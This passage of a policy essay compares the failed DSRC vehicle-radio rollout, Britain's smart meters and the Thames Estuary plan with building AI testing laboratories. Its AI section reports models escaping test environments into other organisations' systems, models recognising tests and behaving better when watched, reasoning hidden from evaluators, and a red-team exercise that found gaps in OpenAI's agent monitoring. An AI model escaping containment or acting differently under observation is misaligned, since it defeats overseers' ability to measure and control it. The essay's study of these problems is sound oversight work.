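In its comments, as reported by the FCC, Utah said that it could not remotely switch off its DSRC units in vehicles and that doing so would be unacceptable anyway. It planned to replace every one with a C-V2X unit before the deadline, working at night to limit disruption. It considered two years adequate for most public agencies and anything shorter unacceptable, because agencies needed time for purchasing, engineering, staff training, testing and installation, and had to fit the cost into public budgets.

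Utah argued that the makers and users of Wi-Fi devices should pay, since they had gained the spectrum. It cited a mid-1990s precedent in which the FCC cleared microwave users out of another band to make room for mobile phone services, and the displaced users received compensation. Opponents replied that the newcomers this time were ordinary owners of Wi-Fi equipment, including schools, libraries and hospitals, and that collecting a fee from them was impractical. They added that DSRC users had wasted the band for 20 years and that nobody should reimburse investment in a failed technology.

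The FCC sided with the opponents. It noted that no licensee owns its frequency and that the law allows the commission to change a licence in the public interest without paying compensation. It also said that agencies had received ample warning and could buy C-V2X equipment within their normal budget cycles. Some DSRC users had begun experimenting with C-V2X by 2020, so the FCC left the cost of switching technologies out of its calculation.

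The argument that agencies had been warned is fair for equipment they bought after December 2019, when the FCC proposed the change. Compensating them for those purchases would have rewarded them for ignoring the risk. The argument is much weaker for earlier purchases, because FCC rules then required DSRC in the band. An agency that had waited would have avoided the loss. The practical objections to charging Wi-Fi users did not rule out compensation from general public funds, although Congress would have had to provide the money. Without some form of compensation, a regulator that changes a standard does not bear the cost of the stranded investment, and other agencies learn that it is safer to let someone else build first.

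### Forecasts of the cost of waiting

In 2017 McGurrin, a transport consultant, tried to estimate what the country would lose by waiting for C-V2X. He compared waiting with a plan he called dual-mode transition, in which carmakers would fit DSRC immediately. Once C-V2X was ready, which he assumed would be five years later, they would fit both radios to new vehicles for 16 years. By then almost all the vehicles with only DSRC would be off the road, and carmakers could fit C-V2X alone.

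He estimates that this plan would save 3,800 to 5,200 more lives over 40 years than waiting. The second radio and extra software would raise the cost of each vehicle's system by about 35% while carmakers were fitting both radios. Nationally, the plan would cost $17 billion to $21 billion more than waiting but bring $87 billion to $195 billion in extra benefits, including fewer injuries and less damage, for a net gain of $70 billion to $174 billion in 2014 dollars. The range reflects different discount rates and estimates of how well the warnings work.

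The calculation assumes that the law requires radios in new vehicles whichever plan the country follows, that the two technologies prevent crashes equally well, and that carmakers add warning software as NHTSA expected. Most of the safety and cost figures come from NHTSA. McGurrin also assumed that vehicle radios were worth having, and called the results rough.

He also considered installing DSRC immediately and dropping it once C-V2X was ready. He rejected this without a full calculation, because too few vehicles would have DSRC by then for the warnings to justify the cost. NHTSA's analysis implied that costs would exceed benefits for the first three to five model years, even if carmakers kept installing DSRC afterwards.

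A University of Michigan estimate published in 2018 put the toll of a three-year delay at up to 8.1 million crashes and 44,000 deaths, far above McGurrin's estimate of 2,200 to 3,100 deaths for the same delay. If a three-year delay simply moves the whole programme back by three years, the Michigan figure implies that vehicle radios would eventually prevent almost 15,000 deaths a year, about 40% of all American road deaths at the time. The figure for crashes implies a similar share, while McGurrin's estimates imply about 3%. Two kinds of junction warning could not plausibly prevent 40% of road deaths. The Michigan figure is best read as an upper limit, because it could be right only if the radios helped with many more kinds of crash, nearly every vehicle had one, and drivers responded well.

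Later events did not test either forecast, because no mandate took effect and neither DSRC nor C-V2X reached enough vehicles to measure lives saved. But McGurrin's assumption of a five-year wait for C-V2X now looks optimistic. The final rules for C-V2X took effect only in February 2025, and the FCC had written three months earlier that deployments were "only just beginning". Without a mandate, C-V2X could also spread much more slowly than he assumed. A longer wait and slower spread would both make the loss from waiting larger than he calculated, if his safety figures were right. However, the FCC also found that other technologies were already providing some of the safety features once planned for DSRC, which would reduce the benefit radios could add.

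The dual-mode plan depended on spectrum. McGurrin cited Qualcomm's statement that the two technologies could coexist on different channels in the band. Coexistence was easy with 75 MHz but much harder with 30 MHz, and in 2024 the FCC refused to keep a separate DSRC channel for even two years. His plan needed two federal agencies to cooperate for about two decades, one requiring the radios and the other protecting their frequencies, but the model did not account for the possibility that either would change its policy.

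These estimates compare a mandated rollout that starts now with one that starts later, so they also don't measure the harm from the FCC's 2020 decision. By 2020 the realistic alternative to C-V2X was more trials of DSRC, which would have saved very few lives.

### Why DSRC failed

One explanation is that the FCC fixed the standard too early. It tied the band to DSRC long before anyone knew whether cellular radios would work, and C-V2X still needed FCC waivers in 2023. That early choice clearly hurt the agencies that bought DSRC, but it does not explain why carmakers stayed away. Drivers benefit from the radios only when vehicles share a standard, and leaving the choice open would have made each early purchase even riskier. DSRC was also barely entrenched, with so few vehicles and licensees that the country switched standards fairly cheaply.

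Another explanation is that C-V2X was better. The FCC thought so, although McGurrin noted that the technical merits were still in dispute in 2017. This could explain why the FCC chose C-V2X in 2020, but not why DSRC was slow to spread in the 17 years before C-V2X had a completed standard, when DSRC had the whole band and no close competitor. C-V2X did not spread quickly either after the FCC chose it.

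Competition for spectrum explains the timing of DSRC's end. If nobody else had wanted the frequencies, the FCC could have left DSRC and its trials in place indefinitely. But Wi-Fi companies had a strong case mainly because the band was almost empty. If tens of millions of cars had been using it, the FCC would have found it much harder to take away 45 MHz.

The late mandate seems to best explain why so few cars had the radios. Carmakers faced an extreme form of excess inertia, and a legal requirement was the obvious way to move them all at once. NHTSA proposed one only in December 2016, six years after the Wi-Fi-based standard was ready and just after a rival appeared. But this is a judgement about a single history, and nobody can observe what carmakers would have done under a mandate in 2011, or whether the warnings would have worked as well on ordinary roads as in the models.

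An early mandate would also have made choosing the wrong standard more harmful. NHTSA projected that 68 million vehicles would have DSRC by the fifth year. If C-V2X had then proved much better, the country would have had to keep an inferior standard, pay for two radios in each new vehicle, or leave 68 million drivers with equipment that would slowly lose its value. Without a mandate, the country was left with a small stranded investment and a large, unmeasured loss of safety. People who see DSRC mainly as a warning against building too early tend to count the abandoned roadside units, which are visible, and overlook the crashes that a working system might have prevented.

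Other countries are only roughly comparable. In 2019 the European Commission proposed rules that would have set a standard for vehicles with a radio, without requiring anyone to fit one. The rules favoured the Wi-Fi-based technology, and the EU's national governments voted them down. China chose C-V2X instead of DSRC, which the FCC cited in 2020 as a sign of momentum towards C-V2X. The FCC also observed that the United States was not the only country where vehicle radios had fallen short of old promises.

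Europe also struggled to agree on a technology, even though it had no American-style fight over Wi-Fi, which weakens explanations that depend on the FCC alone. Europe's experience fits the explanation that a mandate was missing, but it fits others too. China shows that a government can settle the choice of standard. Judging whether that choice saved lives would require data on how many vehicles used the radios and how many crashes the warnings prevented.

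### Limits of the comparison with AI oversight

Unlike vehicle radios, AI tests can be useful without being compatible with one another. A DSRC car surrounded by C-V2X cars receives no warnings. If two laboratories test the same AI model by different methods, one may find a danger that the other missed, and both can tell the developer what they found. The first laboratory can therefore be useful as soon as it opens, whereas the first car with a radio could not be, so the case for building early is stronger for AI testing than it was for DSRC. The two cases are more alike when the purpose is to combine or compare results, such as scores from several laboratories or incident reports from several countries. Even then, staff can sometimes convert old records to a new format, whereas a DSRC message that no nearby car could read has no later use.

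The two cases also differ greatly in how many people must act. Deploying vehicle radios required most of the country's drivers to replace their cars, which takes decades. A duty to give testers access to the most advanced AI models would fall on a handful of companies and could take effect within months. The long, costly early years in NHTSA's projections have no clear equivalent in AI testing. For the same reason, NHTSA's experience is of little use in judging how long a government can delay an AI mandate before the mandate loses most of its value.

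DSRC lost its place partly through competition between technologies and partly because the regulator that had reserved the spectrum took most of it back for a use unrelated to road safety. AI testing needs no reserved frequencies, and a laboratory in one country does not stop another from opening elsewhere, but testing does depend on permission that somebody else can withdraw. Better test methods would not have ended the AI Security Institute's 17-day loss of access to new models. An agency in that position has to consider how secure its access is, as well as which test method will be adopted.

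Vehicle radio and AI also change at different speeds. DSRC had 17 years before a rival standard was complete, and the FCC gave its users two years after the final rules to stop using it. AI evaluators may have to replace a saturated test within a year or two. An AI laboratory will therefore have to discard test methods much more often than Utah has had to replace its radios, and it can budget for this from the start.

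## Separating lasting parts from replaceable parts, and setting dates for decisions

American road agencies had to decide what to build while two radio standards, DSRC and C-V2X, were still competing. The National Academies' *Business Models to Facilitate Deployment of Connected Vehicle Infrastructure* (2020), a guide for state transport departments, breaks a roadside system into components, so readers can see how much of the cost depends on the choice of radio.

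| Component | Rough share of cost | Still useful after a change of radio? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside radios | 15% | No |
| Network links | 10% | Yes |
| Back-office systems | 15% | Yes |
| Signal controllers, cabinets and other roadside equipment | 20% | Yes |
| Application software | 25% | Depends on how programmers wrote it |
| Training | 1% | Mostly |

The shares come from published studies and expert judgement, and they apply to systems past the pilot stage. They add up to 86%, and the remainder includes programme management. Radios for an agency's own vehicles can cost extra.

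If an agency spends $10 million on a complete system and the regulator then chooses a different radio, the agency loses $1.5 million of roadside radios. If its software works only with the old radio, it loses another $2.5 million, for a total of $4 million. Even then, about $4.6 million of equipment, systems and training stays in use. The smaller loss is more likely because applications can work with either radio, according to the National Academies guide. Neither figure includes the labour of removing the old units and testing new ones.

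Network cables and signal controllers are lasting parts, meaning they stay useful whichever technical standard is adopted. A roadside radio is a replaceable part, because it serves one technical approach and its owner should expect to change it. The National Academies calls spending on the lasting parts "no regrets" investment. Connected vehicles need these parts whichever radio they use, and the parts also help with an agency's existing work, such as traffic management. This present-day use matters because cables laid only for connected vehicles would be wasted if few drivers ever had either radio, even though the cables would work with both.

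The National Academies considered it reasonable for an agency to wait, because carmakers, telecommunications companies and the FCC would determine which radio succeeded, and few private cars had one yet. An agency could also start small with services that did not depend on private drivers. It could put radios on its own buses, snowploughs and fire engines, and on the traffic lights along their routes, so that the lights could give those vehicles priority from the first day. This cost about the same as the proprietary priority systems that agencies already bought. Staff would gain experience, and the agency could later add warnings for private cars.

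An agency that followed this advice by buying new DSRC radios in 2020 got at most six years' use from them, while one that bought cables and signal controllers lost nothing when the FCC changed the radio standard.

### A procedure for dividing a system

A similar analysis works for other kinds of infrastructure. The agency first lists the components, including staff, data, legal powers and equipment. It then checks whether each one would still work under every standard that might plausibly win, and whether it would be useful if none did. It builds the lasting components first. For the rest, it defines interfaces, which are published rules for how parts exchange information, so that engineers can change one part without rebuilding another. Finally, it estimates how much the interfaces add to the cost and whether they are worth the money.

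In the hypothetical testing facility from the discussion of real options, two test methods each had a 50% chance of winning, and converting a mismatched facility cost 100, as much as building it. Suppose an interface would cut the conversion cost to 40. The agency then has a 50% chance of saving 60 next year, which is worth 27.3 today at a discount rate of 10%. The interface is worth buying if it adds less than 27.3 to construction costs. If the agency were 90% sure which method would win, the interface would be worth only 5.5, and a single-purpose design might be better.

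Cheaper conversion also changes the best time to build. If conversion costs 40, the full facility is the best plan when a year without oversight causes more than about 38 in harm, down from about 93 (before counting the cost of the interface). If conversion costs 15, the staged build is never the best plan, and the agency should either wait or build everything at once. Flexible design and gradual spending are therefore partly substitutes.

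An interface is worth more to an AI laboratory than to a system that changes once, because the laboratory could save money each time it changes a test. The difficulty is listing the plausible standards, since a component can look neutral only because nobody has yet thought of the standard that would make it useless.

### Britain's first-generation smart meters

A smart meter sends gas or electricity readings to the energy supplier automatically. The British government wanted every supplier to be able to operate every meter through one central network. That network was not ready in 2012, so the government encouraged suppliers to start by installing a first generation of meters that used each supplier's own communications system.

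When a customer changed supplier, the new company often could not communicate with the meter. About 70% of first-generation meters lost their smart functions this way, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out smart meters* (2018), and by the end of June 2018 about 943,000 smart meters were working as ordinary ones. The procedure would have identified the problem, because the part that measures energy and the installers' training would survive any communications standard, but the link to one supplier's system would not.

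The government knew this and meant the first generation to be limited. It expected 5.4 million of these meters, with the second generation ready by June 2014. Suppliers installed the first second-generation meter in July 2017, and by June 2018 there were 12.5 million first-generation meters. The National Audit Office found that the energy department had made no economic assessment of its decision to speed up the rollout. The largest expected benefits, from a more flexible electricity system, would come between 2020 and 2050 and did not require a hurried start.

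Starting early may not have been a mistake, despite the number of failed meters. The auditors estimated that replacing 10% of the 12.5 million meters would add around £140 million to the programme's cost, or £112 each. At that rate, replacing all of them would cost about £1.4 billion. The department estimated that finishing the rollout a year late would reduce net benefits by around £150 million. If waiting three years for better meters would have cost three times as much, £450 million, the early start was worthwhile as long as fewer than about a third of the meters needed early replacement.

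The actual share may be far lower. Engineers found a way to connect most of the old meters to the central network remotely, by translating between the two generations' messages. The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) reports that by May 2023, four months after the deadline, they had moved 11 million and had about 4 million left. The network's operator had warned that more than 500,000 meters, about 3% of the total, might be impossible to move. *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain*, the government's quarterly count, confirms that most have now been moved.

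This comparison is crude. It leaves out the cost of connecting the old meters, the separate systems suppliers had to maintain, and the service customers lost in the meantime. The department's £150 million was also an estimate for finishing late, not starting late. Still, the comparison suggests that building early with the wrong communications can be defensible if engineers can repair the fault remotely.

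The interface also cost more than planned. Between 2013 and 2018, the forecast cost of the central network up to 2025 rose by £0.9 billion, or 51%. The auditors attributed this mainly to extra testing and to the network and the second-generation standard becoming more complex than expected. Much of the complexity came from making hundreds of combinations of meters, suppliers and other equipment work together. A planner who relied on the original bid would have budgeted far too little for the interface.

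Second-generation meters have a separate communications hub, which is now also useful because mobile operators will close their 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2033. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, cites a National Audit Office estimate that 7 million meters could lose coverage as a result. In central and southern Britain, an installer can replace a second-generation hub and leave the meters in place. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Metering Policy Framework* (2026) explains that a first-generation meter and its hub are a single device, so the installer has to replace both.

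*4G Communications Hub only exchange site visits* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, sets the payment to a supplier at £105 for each successful visit to replace only the hub in the year from April 2026. In 2021, suppliers' own installers cost £256 on average to fit a gas and an electricity meter, excluding the meters themselves. The figures come from different years, but replacing only the hub clearly saves a lot when the meters have many years left. It saves much less for first-generation meters, because most of them will reach the end of the department's assumed 15-year meter life by 2033 anyway.

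A separate hub did not solve the problem on its own, because suppliers' existing finance arrangements covered visits to replace a meter but not visits to replace only a hub. Small suppliers in particular might have struggled to pay for these. The government confirmed central funding in February 2024, and Ofgem published the first payment rate two years later. An agency that plans to replace a part therefore needs a contract and a budget for the replacement as well as a suitable design.

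### Thames Estuary 2100

The National Academies guide arranges future services by date. On urban freeways, for example, it places queue warnings in years six to ten, although they depend on how many cars have radios, which a date predicts poorly. An alternative is to use triggers: observable conditions, fixed in advance, that start a decision to expand, replace or close something.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, uses triggers to protect London from tidal floods. The agency assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. A defence built for the extreme case would have been very expensive and perhaps unnecessary, so the agency mapped several adaptive pathways that all start with maintaining and raising the existing walls. Later steps depend on how much the sea rises, and could include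 improving the Thames Barrier, storing floodwater or building a new barrier downstream.

The agency monitors ten indicators, among them mean sea level, the height of storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. It also follows building on the floodplain and public attitudes to flood risk. One important limit is about 50 closures a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the Barrier. When closures will reach that limit depends on the climate.

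Staff can't wait until an indicator reaches its limit, since a new barrier takes decades to plan and build. The latest safe date for a decision is the expected date of reaching the limit minus the lead time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence can cope with another 400 millimetres of sea-level rise, that the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, and that a replacement takes 30 years. The defence will be adequate for 50 years, so the agency has 20 years to decide. If the rise speeds up by 25%, to 10 millimetres a year, the defence will be adequate for 40 years and the agency has 10 years to decide, half as long as before.

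The agency reviews the whole plan about every ten years and makes smaller checks in between. After its first full review, it published a revised plan in 2023. The walls upstream of the Barrier must now be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than the original plan required. Higher walls let the Barrier stay open during smaller surges. The agency must also choose a long-term replacement or improvement for the Barrier by 2040, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. The agency could change the dates without abandoning the plan because it had expected to revise them.

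The same subtraction works for an AI test. Suppose the test saturates at a score of 95%, the best score is rising by 3 points a month, and developing a replacement takes six months. Staff should start on the replacement when the best score reaches 77%. Waiting for 95% would leave the laboratory without a useful test for six months.

Changes in AI come with less dependable warning than rises in sea level. Tide gauges have produced long records that few people dispute, while a single new AI model can pass several thresholds at once. If the warning is likely to be shorter than the time it takes to build the slowest components, the agency has to build those before any trigger is reached and use triggers only for quicker steps, such as moving staff or buying more computing time.

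### Decisions to expand, replace or close

A trigger achieves little unless someone has agreed what follows. People in AI policy call such agreements if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them mainly as promises by developers to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. A government could make similar commitments about its own capacity. For example, if two successive models pass a set score for hacking ability, the laboratory's cyber team could automatically receive the money to double in size.

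*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, proposes a version of this approach for emergencies. Governments would define in advance the conditions that activate crisis powers, subject to democratic accountability, and would draft international agreements in modules that they could combine to suit the crisis. The paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries supported it, which helped them reach agreement fairly quickly.

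Wilkinson and colleagues also compare responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that governments respond best when they can draw on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. Three selected cases cannot establish a general rule, but the conclusion is consistent with the lead times involved. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that a prepared agreement still needs political will when the time comes. In the pandemic, disputes about the origin of the virus and distrust of experts prevented countries from agreeing on the threat. A commitment that depends on a disputed measurement could fail in the same way, so the parties should also agree beforehand who decides whether the condition has been met.

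Many official promises lack any such condition. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero recently chose to require suppliers to take "all reasonable steps" to finish installing smart meters by the end of 2030, rather than set them fixed targets. It says it is prepared to use less flexible measures if it considers progress insufficient. The department had good reasons for flexibility, since suppliers have different mixtures of old and new meters. But it has given suppliers no figure for what would count as insufficient, so it can postpone the decision each year. Its rule for the 2G and 3G closure is firmer. The network's operator has to state when each service will end, and suppliers have to take all reasonable steps to replace the equipment before then.

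A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. Those who want to keep it must argue for renewal, which suits a rule built around one test or measurement that will soon be out of date. A sunset clause works much less well for a laboratory, because skilled permanent staff may leave if they expect their jobs to end. Legislators could therefore let a technical requirement expire after two or three years while giving the institution that administers it a longer or indefinite life. A review date is a milder option that requires officials to examine the rule by a certain day but leaves it in force if they do nothing.

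Legislators can also let an agency update definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend for deciding which models a law covers. British energy ministers had similar freedom with smart meters. They could issue technical specifications and change suppliers' licences without a new act of Parliament each time, which let them replace the first-generation standard with the second. The same freedom also made it easy to delay. In July 2015 the energy department proposed that first-generation meters would stop counting towards suppliers' obligations in August 2017, then extended the date four times, to December 2018. A statute could leave the technical definition to the agency but require it to publish its evidence and get outside approval before postponing a deadline.

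### Options that nobody gives up

The business strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that many investments described as options do not work like options. The holder of a stock option cannot change the share price and can see when the option is not worth using. A manager whose new product fails, however, can try a different design or look for different customers. This makes it hard to prove that the project has failed, so the firm keeps paying for it. If nobody will ever abandon an investment, its cost is not limited to the first stage, and the calculation that justified a small start is wrong.

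The smart meter programme shows how this can happen. The department's contingency plan for serious problems with the second generation of meters was to keep installing the first. The National Audit Office also found that, once installations had begun, the department could not pause them to wait for the new meters without disrupting the supply chain. Because the department had no practical way to pause between stages, any delay to the new meters would predictably lead to wider use of the old ones.

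One reply to Adner and Levinthal is to set the criteria and dates for abandoning a project before it begins. They recognised this option but warned that strict criteria can make a firm discard a project that has discovered something valuable and unplanned. For example, a testing laboratory might fail to predict cyberattacks but become very good at finding weaknesses in developers' safeguards. If the criteria covered only its original purpose, the government would close it despite this success. Strict criteria are safer for replaceable parts, because staff can retire a test on a set date while the laboratory keeps the people and data that produced the unexpected result.

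Fixed criteria also need someone independent to apply them. In November 2016 the energy department's forecasts indicated that it would miss its target of fitting smart meters everywhere by 2020. The government body that reviews major projects would have increased its scrutiny if it had rated delivery as in doubt. The department told the reviewers that value for money did not depend on the 2020 target, and they decided that delivery was not in doubt. The department may have been right about value for money, but missing the target no longer led to more scrutiny. The auditors warned separately that the department's role in promoting smart meters made objective reporting harder.

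### When a new government cancels the capacity

Governments can also close oversight programmes too soon. The US duty to report large AI models and computing clusters never took effect, because it rested on an executive order that the next president revoked. Evidence about the duty's performance did not prompt the revocation, and a carefully chosen closing criterion would not have prevented it. A sunset clause can increase this risk, because opponents of a programme then only have to block its renewal.

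The prospect of cancellation also distorts earlier choices. An agency that fears its system will be cancelled after the next election has a reason to build quickly, sign long contracts and make many organisations depend on the system, so that closing it becomes expensive. This deliberate lock-in protects both the lasting and the replaceable parts, so it can preserve a poor test method along with the laboratory.

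A better protection is to establish the agency in law while leaving its methods easy to change. A legislature can still repeal the law, as it should be able to, but only openly and with enough votes. The agency can also publish its software and keep copies of its records with another public body. A later government could then restart the work without repeating all of it, although it would have to recruit specialists again.

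The source of funding can also help a programme last. A Labour government announced the smart meter mandate in 2008, and coalition and Conservative governments continued it. The law required suppliers to install the meters, and they recovered the cost through energy bills, so most of the programme did not compete for money in the annual budget. But the National Audit Office found that the Treasury had less oversight of it than of other energy schemes that consumers pay for. A levy on AI developers could similarly protect a testing laboratory from budget cuts. Parliament would need another way to examine the laboratory's spending, because ministers would no longer have to defend it in each year's budget.

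## Facilities for evaluating and auditing AI models

Like a roadside radio system, a laboratory that tests AI models has lasting and replaceable parts, but the laboratory's replaceable parts go out of date much sooner. To see which parts last, suppose a public laboratory is testing whether an unreleased model can break into a company's computer network without human help.

### One evaluation from start to finish

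The laboratory first negotiates an access agreement, which settles which version of the model the developer will provide, how long the testers will have it and who may read the results. The agreement should also let them test the model with its safeguards switched off, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and a criminal may later find a way round the refusals. If the developer keeps training the model after handing over a copy, the results may not apply to the version released to the public.

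The testers also need secure computing. Developers rarely let an unreleased model's weights leave their own computers, so testers usually send requests to the model over a protected connection. The laboratory builds an imitation company network for the model to attack, and must isolate that network from the internet. Even leading companies have failed to do this reliably. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

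The staff next write test tasks that range from a trainee's exercise to several days' work for an expert. They define success so that software can recognise it, for example by hiding a secret code on a protected machine and checking whether the model retrieves it. They should also pay human specialists to attempt the same tasks, because a model that scores 60% is worse than the experts if they score 90% and better if they score 20%.

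The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They adjust the instructions, provide hacking tools and decide how many attempts to allow. If the model succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten, it will probably look harmless in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is the better guide to the danger, because an intruder who can keep trying without being caught needs only one success.

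Evaluation scores are also uncertain. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and those tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Even a model that fails all 50 attempts at the hardest task could have a true success rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The laboratory has to judge what the score implies outside the test. An imitation network may be easier to attack than a real one because no security staff are watching for intruders, or harder because it has no careless employees. The final report goes to the developer and perhaps to ministers. The public version has to omit details that would help an attacker, but the laboratory can keep the full logs and rescore them if it later finds a mistake in its grading.

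Nobody has measured how long each component stays useful. The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

| Component | Lasting or replaceable | Estimated useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Lasting | Until legislators change it |
| Voluntary access agreement | Lasting in form, but insecure | One to three years, or until the developer withdraws |
| Secure rooms and isolated networks | Lasting | Five to ten years |
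| Computers | Lasting | About five years |
| Staff skills | Lasting | Many years, with regular retraining |
| Software for running tests | Lasting, if its parts are separate | Three to five years |
| Logs and human scores | Lasting | Five years or more |
| Tasks | Replaceable | Six months to two years |
| Instructions and tools given to the model | Replaceable | One generation of models, often under six months |
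| Score that triggers concern | Replaceable | One to two years |

The parts that take longest to set up, such as trained staff and legal powers, are mostly the ones that last. This favours building in stages, with a laboratory hiring people and negotiating access before it commits to a set of tests. However, writing a week-long task and paying experts to attempt it can cost a great deal, even though the task may be useful for only a year.

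Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, keeps most of these parts separate. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that grades the results. If a new model needs different tools, staff can change the solver and keep the tasks. They can also run the same test on models from different developers. The design suits tasks with gradable results, such as breaking into a machine. It helps less in studies of whether a model makes a novice better at laboratory work, where most of the effort goes into recruiting and supervising people.

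### How quickly a test goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, went from almost impossible for AI models to nearly solved in eight months. It puts a model into unfamiliar environments, similar to simple video games, and leaves it to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

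The same model produced both scores, so the 30-point gap came from the setup. This makes it hard to rank models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A laboratory that used only that setup would have ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but adapting the setup for Astra alone would have reversed the order. A fair comparison would require comparable effort to draw out each model's ability, and there is no agreed way to measure that effort.

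If the best score on the standard setup had risen steadily to Fable's 79%, it would have gained almost 10 points a month. A laboratory that needs six months to write a new test, and considers a test saturated at 95%, would have had to start writing the replacement when the best score was about 36%, or about 20% on the adapted setup. In practice, one new model can bring much of the increase at once, so a laboratory probably needs to be preparing the next test when it publishes the current one.

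Tests of dangerous abilities have stayed useful for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute gives models software tasks that take a person an hour, because a model that can work unaided for long periods is harder to supervise. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed less than 5% of these tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% two years later. In hacking tests, models could complete tasks for apprentices with under a year's experience in 2023, and some expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, in 2025. A laboratory that had kept only its apprentice-level tasks would have missed most of this improvement. These results are a year old, so current models can probably complete more of the tasks.

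One way to make a test last longer is to measure performance on a scale without a maximum. METR, an independent research group in California, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow from two hours to 16 hours in 21 months. A laboratory whose longest task takes 16 hours could keep using the scale, but it would then have to write longer tasks, and finding people to attempt a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

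Models also increasingly show signs of knowing that they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model, reported more such signs than before. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the laboratory will measure a rate of 0.4%, one-fifth of the true figure. A tougher scoring rule would not correct the error. Testers can make their tasks more like ordinary work, or they can examine records of real use, which requires still more cooperation from the developer. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves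 evaluators with less evidence about how models reach their answers.

### What governments and independent evaluators have built

The best-documented public laboratory is Britain's AI Security Institute, which reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing. It tested over 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

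The AI Security Institute's legal position is much weaker than its finances. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers can rename it or redirect its work without a vote in Parliament. It opened under a Conservative government as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after the 2024 election, then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Its leadership has also changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, the director at the end of 2025, had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). By November 2026 the institute had two new directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Even so, it has survived a change of governing party and has more money than before, so political changes have so far affected its name and priorities more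 than its existence.

The American centre is less secure than its British counterpart. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more emphasis on supporting industry and assessing foreign models. Winter and Bullock write that Britain spends about ten times as much, which implies an American budget of roughly £7 million. Congress has not established the centre in law. The National Security Agency is responsible for the most consequential federal test, for "covered frontier models". The centre's staff may keep their skills through these changes, but a developer negotiating with them has reason to wonder who will be in charge next year.

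The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The AI Act lets the European Commission, through the office, evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and the 2026 amendments added powers over other AI systems that it supervises. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers and policy officials as well as technical experts. The office's main public output on advanced models has been guidance, such as the code of practice. It can hire outside evaluators to gain skills quickly, but this leaves it dependent on a small group of specialists whom companies and other governments also want.

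METR has no legal powers, but developers have sometimes given it very deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, describes three weeks' work inside OpenAI by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent group. They examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found important gaps in its coverage. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. The researchers could do the work only because OpenAI had invited them and given them access.

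None of these bodies combines a laboratory like Britain's with legal powers like Europe's. Britain would need a statute to gain such powers, and the AI Office would need to recruit and train more testers. It is hard to say which would take longer. Parliament could pass a short law within months if ministers wanted one, but Britain alone could not easily enforce a right to examine unreleased American models.

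### Hiring auditors before there is a standard

An evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for both kinds of skill. Companies that train advanced models are to set up controls that monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether they work. A committee of independent board members is to receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino reported that the six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

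The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed these in December, according to Stan.

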